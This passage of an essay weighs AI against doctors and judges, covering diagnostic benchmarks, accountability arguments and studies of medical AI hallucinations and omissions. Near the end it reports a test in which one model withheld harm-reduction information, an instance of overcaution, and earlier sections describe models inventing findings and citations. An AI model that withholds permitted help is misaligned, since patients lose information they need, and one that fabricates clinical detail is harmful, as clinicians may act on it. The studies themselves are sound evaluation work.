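After these roles debate, the panel asks more questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. One model plays all five roles by following different instructions, so the panel has no knowledge beyond that model's. The roles only make the model apply its knowledge in a more disciplined way.

### Accuracy and cost

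In the *Science* study, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 journal cases correctly, while doctors who could look things up got 36.1% right, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that doctors without textbooks or online references got 22% right. Part of the doctors' disadvantage therefore came from the limits of one person's memory.

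The test also priced each investigation. In the preprint's version, a round of questions counts as a $300 visit, and medical tests cost what a large US health system charged for them in 2023. The costs below come from 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news portal article that draws on the researchers' public manuscript.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
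| Doctors with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the doctors comes from the underlying model, GPT-5, which alone beat them by almost 43 percentage points. The panel added about four more. Its larger contribution was cutting the cost of GPT-5's investigations by about $3,000 per case. MAI-DxO still spent more than the doctors unless the researchers had it track its spending and cancel unnecessary tests. When it did, the tests and visits cost about $2,800 per correct diagnosis, compared with about $13,100 for the doctors.

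In one case, the panel reached a diagnosis that GPT-5 alone missed. The patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, had bleeding gums and had lost teeth. GPT-5 focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with an explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass (surgery that can reduce the absorption of nutrients) and a diet with very little fruit. It raised scurvy as a possible diagnosis, and a blood test for vitamin C confirmed it.

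The model has no body and has never had scurvy, but hardly any doctor today has had it either. Diagnosing the case required knowledge of what the disease does and a readiness to revise the first idea. This is a grasp of causes, or at least something that works like one, and it does not seem to have required lived experience.

### What changed after the preprint

The 2025 preprint reported a wider gap. MAI-DxO, then running on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 79.9% of cases correctly at about $2,400 per case. Its most expensive version, which combined the work of several panels, reached 85.5%. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963 per case, and the best of them scored 41%.

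Those doctors worked under unusual conditions. Nori and colleagues barred them from search engines, language models and other online medical sources, because the published cases are on the internet and a search might have turned up the answer. They also told the doctors to complete as many cases as they could, and the doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In ordinary practice, doctors can look up a rare disease or ring a colleague.

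In the *Science* version, one group of doctors could use references, and the system was a little more than twice as accurate as they were, down from "four times as accurate" in the earlier version. This fairer comparison narrowed the gap mostly because the doctors scored higher, as the system's accuracy on the journal cases hardly changed. The *Science* version also added results for GPT-5 and a second set of 325 cases from emergency department records.

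### Emergency patients and ordinary records

The emergency cases matter because they are closer to what hospitals see every day. ICT&health reports that MAI-DxO got 80.3% of them right and the doctors 46.8%. The gap was about 34 percentage points, compared with 47 on the journal's puzzles.

If the argument from experience is right, a model should fall further behind people as cases become less typical. Here the model's lead was larger on the less typical cases. This result counts against the strong claim that reliable judgement requires experience, at least when a case is unusual because the disease is rare. It doesn't test cases that are unusual because of something a patient is ashamed to mention.

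An earlier 2026 study in *Science* used real emergency records in another way. M3 Global Research identifies it as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, by Brodeur and colleagues. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* that OpenAI's o1 model named the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases, compared with roughly 50% to 55% for physicians. In another task, scored on how well they explained their thinking and next steps, o1 got a perfect score in 98% of cases and attending physicians in 35%.

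*Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, in the newsletter youcanknowthings, objected that the comparison on emergency records used only two physicians, neither of whom was an emergency doctor. It added that emergency doctors have to decide quickly who is in danger and what to do next, often before anyone knows the diagnosis, rather than list likely diagnoses from a chart. Two people are too few to represent a profession, so the study is better evidence that o1 could use ordinary records than that it beats emergency doctors.

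In a third study from 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues tested language models on successive stages of diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms, a weakness that a score for final answers would not show. M3 Global Research says they tended to settle on one condition too early when several were possible. Nori and colleagues saw the same problem in o3 when it worked alone, and Dr. Challenger exists to counter it. Someone who judges by performance can accept these findings, but the record then has to cover the stages of a diagnosis, since a patient may need treatment before the last test comes back.

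### Objections to the Microsoft study

**The journal cases could not measure false alarms.** Every patient in them turned out to have something worth publishing, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Suppose 1,000 people see a doctor about tiredness and bruising, and one of them has scurvy. A system that catches that patient but also suspects scurvy in 2% of the others would raise about 20 false alarms, none of which would show up in a test on the journal cases. The researchers said in the preprint that the system needed testing where diseases occur at their normal rates. The emergency cases partly meet this need, although people who come to an emergency department are more likely to be seriously ill than people who visit a family doctor.

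**The training data may have included the answers.** The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but developers may have trained models on them anyway. To check for this, the researchers set aside the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, and did not run the system on them until they had finished designing it. Most were published after the tested models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, which is good evidence that memorization doesn't explain the preprint's results. This check weakens with each new model, because its training data may include cases that the previous model's did not. The emergency records also help, since a patient's hospital file is less likely than a famous journal article to be in the training data.

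**The doctors were generalists.** Of the 21 doctors in the preprint, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, but the test gives no credit for a good referral. The researchers answer that no single doctor could master the whole range of cases, and that a language model combines a generalist's breadth with specialists' depth. They ask whether future tests should compare AI with a whole hospital team.

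The reply is fair for a patient whose only alternative is one doctor, as in many remote places. It does not show that MAI-DxO would beat a good hospital, where specialists confer. EconoTimes notes that the *Science* study did not include specialist teams either.

**No patient was present.** Participants typed questions and the Gatekeeper answered in clinical language. Another of the preprint's cases suggests what a test without a patient leaves out. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked early whether he had swallowed hand sanitizer and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

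The question was clever, but the Gatekeeper had the file and answered truthfully. A real patient might have been too ashamed to tell the truth, and the doctor would have had to notice the hesitation or find a kinder way to ask. According to the argument from experience, people should do better at this, but the test didn't give them a chance to do better or the machine a chance to fail.

The researchers accept that their results do not establish how the system would perform in a clinic. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which emergency patients will interact directly with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), which *Nature Medicine* published with a table of similar comparisons, makes the same reservation about the whole field in its introductory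 note. According to the note, leading models can match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks, but most of the studies use simulated or structured cases and do not establish safety with real patients.

Microsoft built the system, wrote the test and designed the grading, so the test could favour the system by accident. The set-aside cases and the doctors' checks make this less likely, and a test run by someone with no financial interest in the system would reduce the risk further.

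These objections all concern differences between the test and practice, which a better test could address, rather than the machine's lack of experience as such. Supporters of the performance view can therefore welcome them and still hold that the current results deserve considerable weight. On the narrow question of diagnosis from written facts, there is now strong evidence that AI names the right disease more often than a generalist working alone.

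### What advocates want

The advocates differ over what should follow from such results. Charlotte Blease's *Dr Bot: Why Doctors Can Fail Us—and How AI Could Save Lives* (2025) begins with the failures of existing care. If patients already suffer from missed diagnoses and long waits, then keeping AI out of primary care also harms people, though nobody attributes that harm to a decision. The performance view is most persuasive here, because anyone who wants to wait for better evidence also has to account for the harm done by waiting.

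Reason's *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026) takes a milder position. It doesn't expect "robo-docs" to take over healthcare soon, but argues that "they could do more to assist human doctors—if we let them." *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), from the medical reference service epocrates, is more cautious. It says models may now offer high-quality second opinions, particularly early on when information is scarce, but should remain an aid until trials have followed real patients.

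This view is harder to apply in court, because there is usually no test that can confirm a verdict or sentence as a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed a substitute in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Experts would read judicial opinions by a machine and by human judges without knowing which was which. If they regularly preferred the machine's opinions, he argued, "we should in principle accept it as a judge", provided it was secure against hacking. For Volokh, it doesn't matter whether anything like human judgement produced the opinions, because litigants have to live with the result.

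Another approach is to score judges on questions where the law gives a clear answer, as an experiment comparing GPT-5 with human judges did. Consistency can also be a measure. The 50 federal judges who read the extortion file disagreed on the sentence, so they could not all have been right. A machine that gave the same sentence every time would at least treat like cases alike.

Each substitute measures less than a confirmed diagnosis does. A machine that sentenced everyone convicted of extortion to 20 years would be perfectly consistent but might be unjust. Volokh's experts would judge how well an opinion is argued from the facts as stated, and language models are trained to produce text that readers rate highly. An opinion could win the contest even if the judge had believed the wrong witness. To catch that error, the experts would need independent knowledge of what happened, which nobody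 has in most disputed trials.

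## The view that some decisions must stay with people

Some people would refuse to let a machine send anyone to prison even if it won Volokh's contest and always identified which witness to believe. They hold that certain decisions belong to people for reasons that don't depend on how often a machine is right, so no test result could refute their view.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons people may want a judge to decide case by case. The practical reason is that an algorithm lacks some relevant information, which a better algorithm could fix. People may also regard a human decision as morally superior and more legitimate, and improving the algorithm would not remove that reason. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue for keeping some judgement in human hands even if machines become "demonstrably superior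 in every utilitarian sense".

In *Susskind*, Rose (2026) reports that even Richard Susskind, a British writer who expects AI to take over most legal work, thinks criminal law might be different, because society may regard human involvement as important in itself. Susskind argues that lawyers who doubt whether a machine can exercise judgement are confusing a process with its outcome, since people use judgement to manage uncertainty and machines manage it by other means.

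### Someone has to answer for the outcome

The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman make the medical case for this view in a commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, which UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes at length. They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at diagnosing from written cases and health records. Their argument concerns the next step, choosing which risks the patient should run.

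In a hypothetical case, an 82-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat. Guidelines recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, but she lives alone and falls about once a month, and a fall while taking the drug could cause a fatal bleed. The trials behind the guidelines included few people like her. After talking it over with her, her doctor might decide against the drug. Parsons and Rodman think doctors are often right to depart from the textbook in this way, but that "someone must answer for that deviation". If she later has a stroke, her family can ask the doctor to explain the decision.

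Parsons and Rodman call this accountability the clinician's enduring role, but say it is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor who signs whatever the machine recommends would not meet that condition.

Part of their argument is about performance. They say that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again considers how to preserve the relationship. Researchers could test whether having a stake leads to better choices. It might not, since a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on such a test, because they say a machine could not take responsibility for the stroke even if it had chosen just as well.

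A hospital could perhaps answer for a machine's decision. Hospitals already answer for faulty equipment and bad procedures, and one that let a machine decide about blood thinners could apologise, pay compensation and stop using the machine. It has more money than a doctor and can correct the same mistake for every later patient. Courts can also hold organisations liable for what their AI systems do. Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, describes a legal statement by a UK taskforce he chairs. The taskforce takes the view that businesses are likely to be liable under English law if they use a chatbot that gives consumers false information and harms them.

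The hospital has more difficulty explaining a particular decision, because the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its recommendation. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports a lecture in which Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, also raised this problem. Doctors can be wrong about their own reasons too, but the family can at least question the person who weighed the falls against the stroke.

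The argument from responsibility is therefore strong when nobody answers for the machine, and weaker when a hospital fully answers for it. Parsons and Rodman could reply that the hospital answers only for a policy covering thousands of patients, while this woman is owed someone who thought about her. That reply is good when the choice depends on what she values, but has little force when the task is reading her blood test.

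A court service could also compensate people whom a machine wrongly imprisoned. Judges rarely pay compensation for their mistakes, because English and American law generally protects them from being sued over their rulings. They are accountable mainly because they must give reasons and their decisions can be appealed. An appeal court could review a machine's rulings too, and Vos asks whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human judge. A person would then be answerable only for the rulings that someone appeals.

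### Relying on a machine without trusting it

In *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), the philosopher Joshua Hatherley expects that if AI surpasses doctors at their main tasks, doctors will have an obligation to defer to it. He thinks something would then be lost, because patients would depend on a system they can rely on but cannot trust.

He illustrates the difference with two examples. Stan, a thief, has watched Jane leave home at nine every Monday and plans to burgle her house next week. He relies on her to keep to her routine, but it would be odd to say he trusts her to. Brendan has a painful chronic illness and has seen the same family doctor for 15 years. When the pain gets worse, he goes to her, confident that she will help.

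Philosophers give several accounts of what Brendan has and Stan lacks. Russell Hardin says that trust includes believing that the other person takes my interests into account because they are mine. Annette Baier describes it as reliance on someone's good will. Others say that trusting people means believing that they *ought* to do something, as well as predicting that they will. Hatherley argues that AI meets none of these conditions. He says it has no motives, and that if it misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He compares trusting an AI with trusting the sun to rise.

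Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies that if trust requires motives, software obviously cannot be trustworthy, but that this does not matter. He compares the complaint to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. He says people mostly care whether the algorithm is accurate and consistent. He also denies that trust creates obligations. In his example, a Jehovah's Witness refuses a life-saving blood transfusion from his daughter and trusts his doctor not to tell his wife about the option. The doctor stays silent and the patient dies. Mainz finds it implausible that the patient's trust gave the doctor a moral duty to stay silent.

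The example damages one of Hatherley's premises, but the argument doesn't need that premise. A doctor's duties might come from her profession rather than from her patients' trust, and the machine would still have no such duties. The "so what" objection is more serious, because to meet it Hatherley must show what a patient loses. Hatherley's partial answer is that patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and to keep to a treatment, so less trust could mean worse health. Someone who judges by performance would agree that this matters, and would want to measure it.

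Patients might also place their trust elsewhere. *Intentional machines* defends trust in medical AI on the grounds that the technology carries human intentions. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) considers trust in the institution that uses the machine. A hospital has obligations, and patients can blame it if it tests its systems carelessly. Hatherley expressly leaves trust in institutions aside, so his argument is compatible with a patient who relies on the machine and trusts the hospital, although Brendan would still miss his doctor.

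### The patients whom a better machine would have helped

Keeping a decision with people does harm if they are less accurate than a machine. Suppose doctors choose the wrong treatment for 60 patients in 1,000 and a machine does so for 40. A rule that leaves the choice to doctors then harms 20 more patients in every 1,000, on balance. Whoever wrote the rule should have to answer for that additional harm, even though the doctors can answer for their own mistakes.

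Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist, and three co-authors think medicine will soon face this choice. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), they predict that AI alone will give better care than doctors in tasks such as diagnosis, choosing tests and managing chronic disease. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (*Medical Economics*, 2026) notes that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations, and that one co-author runs the health company Curai Health while another has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These are reasons to doubt the forecast, but they don't help someone who already accepts that the machine is more accurate.

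John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, says doctors have to stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he doubts that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many wouldn't, and a patient who understands the odds may reasonably prefer a doctor. But one patient's preference doesn't justify denying AI treatment to another patient who wants it.

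Parsons and Rodman have a better answer, which is that doctors can use the machine's diagnosis and then decide with the patient what to do. When the decision depends on the patient's goals, as with the blood thinner, no single treatment is correct, so it is less clear what a more accurate machine would get right.

This answer doesn't cover all of treatment, though. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted it in the usual way. Few patients would wait an extra six weeks so that a person could be responsible for the decision. Mainz holds that doctors must follow an algorithm that consistently performs better, all things considered. A doctor could do so and still answer for the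 result, as she does when she acts on a laboratory test. Accountability may even give her a reason to use AI, since the UK taskforce's statement also discusses when professionals would be liable for *not* using it to protect patients.

### The burden of a guilty verdict

Punishment raises a different concern, because a court deliberately imposes harm. Chakravarti begins *AI is showing up in court cases* with the film *Mercy* (2026), in which an AI judge gives a man accused of murdering his wife a "guilt score" of 97.5%, and the court will execute him unless he gets it down to 92% within 90 minutes. Chakravarti, who studies juries, thinks such a score misrepresents what a verdict is. Jurors know they might inflict pain on an innocent person, and she thinks feeling the gravity of this is essential to judging. For her, the verdict symbolises a willingness to be accountable for imposing punishment.

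She also distinguishes the quantity of doubt from its quality. A machine can estimate how likely it is that the defendant did it. Jurors have to ask what kind of doubt they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence is insufficient. A machine might learn to sort doubts this way too, so the distinction alone doesn't rule it out. But the film's 92% threshold is a problem because someone must have decided in advance how much risk of executing an innocent person was acceptable, without having to look at any of the defendants.

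The jury system raises an objection to the claim about accountability. English and American juries deliberate in private and normally give no reasons, and nobody can dismiss them for a mistaken verdict or make them defend it. If accountability means explaining a decision and facing consequences for it, a judge who publishes an opinion is more accountable than a jury, and a machine whose records an expert can inspect might be too.

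Chakravarti's own historical source, the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, adds to the difficulty. He traces reasonable doubt to medieval Christians who feared judging and punishing because they believed those tasks belonged to God. He suggests that requiring unanimity gave jurors "moral comfort" because the twelve could "diffuse" the responsibility "among themselves". On this account, part of the jury's design lightens each juror's burden.

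An appeal court could overturn a machine's conviction that the evidence doesn't support, just as it can overturn a jury's. This weakens the reply that the court system, through public trials and appeals, answers for jurors. Defenders of juries seem to do better by conceding that jurors don't answer to anyone in particular and arguing that the burden matters because people who punish should have to face what they are doing. Jurors still have to face it when they deliberate in secret and share the burden with eleven others.

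It is unclear who benefits when jurors feel the burden of convicting someone. If the burden makes them more careful, they should convict fewer innocent people, and their record could be compared with a machine's. If it doesn't, an innocent person in prison gains little from the jurors' distress. The best remaining argument is that a society in which nobody has to feel this burden might come to punish too easily, which a test of accuracy on individual cases would not detect.

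### Judges who could be in the defendant's place

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that public confidence in the courts depends on human decisions, because people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports the argument, which he made in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. He also makes an argument from experience, writing that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies".

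Some evidence supports this view. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI ones. In the workshops for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), one participant was willing to give up some accuracy for "more of a two-way street of dialogue". A few others worried that a very accurate system's decisions would be harder to overturn. This is a problem for anyone the system misjudges, because people are less likely to believe them if the system is usually right.

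But acceptance can change. Vos points out that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without human intervention. He expects litigants to gain confidence in machines once they prove at least as reliable as judges, and thinks many may prefer a cheap decision in minutes to waiting months or years for one. If he is right, Sumption's claim about acceptance describes today's public but is not a permanent reason to keep human judges.

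Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgement. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant, which makes the verdict an act of self-government. A machine cannot stand trial, so they say the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants. In their later article, they add that being able to imagine the roles reversed makes mercy possible, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

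Role-reversibility is an appealing principle, but it describes many real courts only loosely. A prosperous judge who hears a charge of sleeping rough could in theory face the same charge, but she knows she won't. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises the deeper objection that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. For instance, if the point is to stop judges from treating people in ways they would not tolerate themselves, legislators who live under the law could limit the sentences a machine can give. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would presumably answer that the principle matters in itself, and it is hard to see how evidence could settle that disagreement.

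Accountability also requires that nobody can quietly control the judge. Sharp warned that a model bought by the government may reflect the government's priorities without anyone acting improperly, and that courts could remain formally independent while depending on technology they cannot inspect. So a machine that was accurate when the government bought it could stop being impartial after an update. This concern applies even if the public has grown used to machine judges.

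Vos's solution is to allow machine decisions when the parties freely consent with full information, and to preserve the right to a human judge for everyone else. *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026) reports that Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference that AI could decide simple traffic or parking cases. Consent works well for two companies arguing over an invoice, but it means less when the alternative is a two-year wait for a human judge, and least of all when a defendant must stay in jail until one is free.

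The three views disagree on five questions. How often do AI errors go unnoticed, as people who accept the argument from experience fear? Is AI that is accurate on written cases also accurate with real people, who may be frightened, ashamed or unable to say what is wrong? Should sympathy influence judges, or does it mostly lead them to treat similar cases differently? Is there a right prison sentence for a crime, or a right award for a lost leg? Without one, no machine can be shown to be more accurate than a person. And can human reviewers who are responsible for a machine's advice also catch its mistakes?

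## Invented and missing facts in clinical use

An AI error can go unnoticed because it reads as smoothly as the rest of the answer, or because it leaves nothing on the page to notice. How common such errors are in medicine depends on which ones researchers count. There are at least five kinds:

- A model invents a finding when it describes something the scan or chart does not contain, such as a fracture line in an unbroken wrist.
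- It invents a source when it cites an article that nobody wrote, although the advice the citation supports may still be sound.
- It elaborates on a false detail when the question mentions something that doesn't exist and the answer builds on it. Researchers once tested a system with "Aadhises", a disease they had made up, and a model that explained how to treat it would be making this error.
- It distorts a record when a summary or transcript departs from the original. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, give the example of a patient who reports chest pain and a system that describes abdominal discomfort.
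- It omits something that a competent professional would have included. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, describe a 2025 pharmacy test in which 75% of the AI systems overlooked contraindications, which are reasons not to give a patient a particular drug.

A doctor can check a citation or re-examine the wrist, but nothing in the AI's answer prompts her to look for a warning it left out.

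### False details in the question

Language models elaborate on fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases, according to *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). Omar, Sorin and colleagues created 300 patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease, and gave them to six models. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

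The worst of the six models hallucinated in 82% of cases, and the average was 66%. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44% and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53% to 23%. Making the models always choose the likeliest next piece of text made no significant difference. This result is expected if the likeliest continuation of a question about an invented disease is a description of the disease.

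GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the 82% figure no longer shows how leading models perform. The weakness still matters because real questions also contain false details, such as a misspelt drug name or a diagnosis the patient has misremembered. The hospital group's chief AI officer said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that "a single misleading phrase can prompt a confident yet entirely wrong answer".

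*Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, September 2026), a dental audit, tested the same weakness in a mixture of older and newer models. Allaf and Ozcan asked GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 100 questions about orthodontics, all without web search. Forty-five of the questions included something that does not exist, either as the subject of the question or as a detail in a realistic one, such as an invented brand of bracket listed among real brands.

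Errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of the answers to these 45 questions and 1.8% of the answers to the rest. The rate was similar whether the invention was the question's subject (29.0%) or a passing detail (24.8%). But the scoring rules account for part of the gap between these questions and the ordinary ones. The most common dangerous error was describing a treatment protocol that doesn't exist, and the rules could detect this only where the researchers had planted an invention, so a protocol that a model made up unprompted would not have counted.

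### Findings and sources that do not exist

Models also invent facts when the question is accurate. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, Von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 180 images, divided equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They showed each model every image twice, first asking only for the most likely diagnosis, then adding the patient's age, sex and main complaint. They used the models between December 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe systems that are now old.

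Of the 2,520 assessments, 74.4% contained a hallucination, defined as a finding absent from the image or an error about the type of scan or the part of the body. Nearly all were invented findings. With clinical context, the reported hallucination rate fell from 83.5% to 67.4%, and the rate of correct diagnoses rose from 10.6% to 24.0%. (The count given for the 83.5% figure, 1,026 of 1,260, works out at 81.4%.)

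The context seems to have improved the models' guesses more than their reading of the images. Many answers named the symptoms or the patient's age as the reason for the diagnosis and mentioned no specific feature of the image. The descriptions could also mislead someone who had only the text, because they made the diagnosis look well supported. Radiologists judged that 95.6% of Gemini 2.0's descriptions fitted the diagnosis it gave, whether or not the findings were really in the image, but more than half of its assessments contained a hallucination.

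Each model saw only a single still image, while a radiologist can scroll through a whole scan. This made the test harder, but radiologists had made it easier by picking the image that showed the problem most clearly.

Invented sources are easier to count because a computer can look them up. In the dental audit, an automatic search could not verify any of the citations in 69 answers. Allaf and Ozcan checked all 143 article identifiers in those answers by hand, and none existed. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer, of which 48.9% were untraceable, or about five per answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave three per answer, of which 15.8% were untraceable, or about one for every two answers. Allaf and Ozcan also cite an early, now outdated analysis of ChatGPT, in which 47% of the medical references were invented, 46% were real but inaccurate, and 7% were correct.

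One of the few counts of errors in records is also out of date. In a 2024 study that Adiniaev and colleagues review, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 extracted the results of memory and dementia tests from about 700 clinical notes. GPT-4 invented three scores and LLaMA-2 invented 27. The comparison favoured GPT-4, because the researchers had made their answer key by correcting GPT-4's output. Only two of the 11 dementia studies in the review counted hallucinations. An invented score could do lasting damage, since the next doctor may read it in the summary and never open the note. A transcript that drops the "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" would be dangerous in the same way.

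### Errors that could change treatment

Allaf and Ozcan mainly asked whether hallucination rates track clinical risk. By the usual definition, which counts any unsupported element, 449 of the 500 dental answers (89.8%) contained a hallucination. Only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that could change how a dentist treats a patient. Most of the others had faults such as an untraceable citation, which makes advice hard to check, or an invented appliance, which wastes the time of anyone who tries to order it.

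The usual rate also exaggerated the differences between the models on serious errors. The five models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% for hallucinations of any kind, but only from 10% to 16% for errors that could change treatment. A clinic that chose the model with the lowest overall rate would mostly be choosing the one with the fewest citation errors. The study was too small to establish whether the six-point difference in serious errors was real.

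The 89.8% includes 78 answers that were counted as faulty only because the researchers could not check a citation after their request to the database failed. Without those answers, the rate falls to 74.2%.

The 13.0% also depends on judgement, because Allaf and Ozcan decided for themselves, after their main analysis, which errors were serious. Across the six boundaries they tried, the overall rate was between 2.1 and 7.9 times the serious one. They also arguably treat invented sources too lightly, since a dentist might follow doubtful advice because a journal article appears to support it.

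Basu and Huynh describe another scale, the MediHall Score, which gives 0 for inventing or omitting a disease, 0.3 for getting the type of disease wrong, 0.6 for a wrong attribute such as size or location, and 1 for a correct statement. On this scale, placing a tumour in the left kidney instead of the right is a fairly mild error, even though a surgeon relying on it could operate on the wrong kidney. A fixed scale can rank kinds of error, but the harm also depends on how the answer is used.

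### What an answer leaves out

The NOHARM benchmark grades errors, including omissions, by the harm they could do to a particular patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, *First, do NOHARM*) chose 100 cases across ten specialties from questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists at Stanford. They altered details to protect the patients' privacy and listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response.

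Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that leaving the action out could severely harm the patient, and a 1 means that taking it could. Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. A language model then compared each AI system's answer with the list of rated actions, and its grades agreed with doctors' grades at least as closely as the doctors' grades agreed with each other.

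One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a drug that helps the immune system attack the cancer. She wants her next dose in two weeks. Two models gave different advice, though both answers read like a careful doctor's. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, called another attempt reasonable and suggested a slower infusion with preventive drugs, but warned that her next reaction might be worse.

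The current results come mostly from tests in May and June 2026. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four AI tools that search the medical literature before answering. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. By the same scoring, a doctor who did nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Every AI system did better, so a patient with no access to a specialist might still gain from a flawed answer.

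Under this scoring, what a plan omits matters more than how many things it omits. A mild error has a weight of 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24. Suppose a case calls for seven actions: one urgent action with the severe weight, two with the moderate weight and four with the mild, for a total of 44 points. A plan that omits only the urgent action includes six of the seven but earns only 20 of the 44 points for completeness.

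A later round, in July 2026, included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, reports that Ask, Doximity's assistant for doctors, scored highest. OpenEvidence, which makes a rival tool, complained that the researchers had allowed a retest. Wu and colleagues report that they retested one system, which they do not name, after hearing that it was being updated during the first test. They published both results. They found no statistically significant differences in severe error rates among the four medical tools, so the order at the top may not mean much.

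According to Lazarus, the cardiologist Eric Topol, who co-chairs Doximity's review programme, wants omissions as close to zero as possible. If that were the only aim, a model could meet it by recommending every conceivable test, and patients would then undergo procedures they don't need. NOHARM therefore also lowers a system's score when it recommends inappropriate actions.

The share of omissions is probably somewhat too high, because the grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist answering a colleague's question might leave to the colleague. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates apply to this set of cases and are not estimates of how often patients are harmed.

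A model may also leave out information it knows. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of clinical omissions, scores the harm they could cause on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction, which usually means making a risky habit less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Anthropic's Opus scored 0. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 0 in several emergency scenarios. Perhaps its training had made it reluctant to discuss harm reduction, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

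### Why the rates differ so widely

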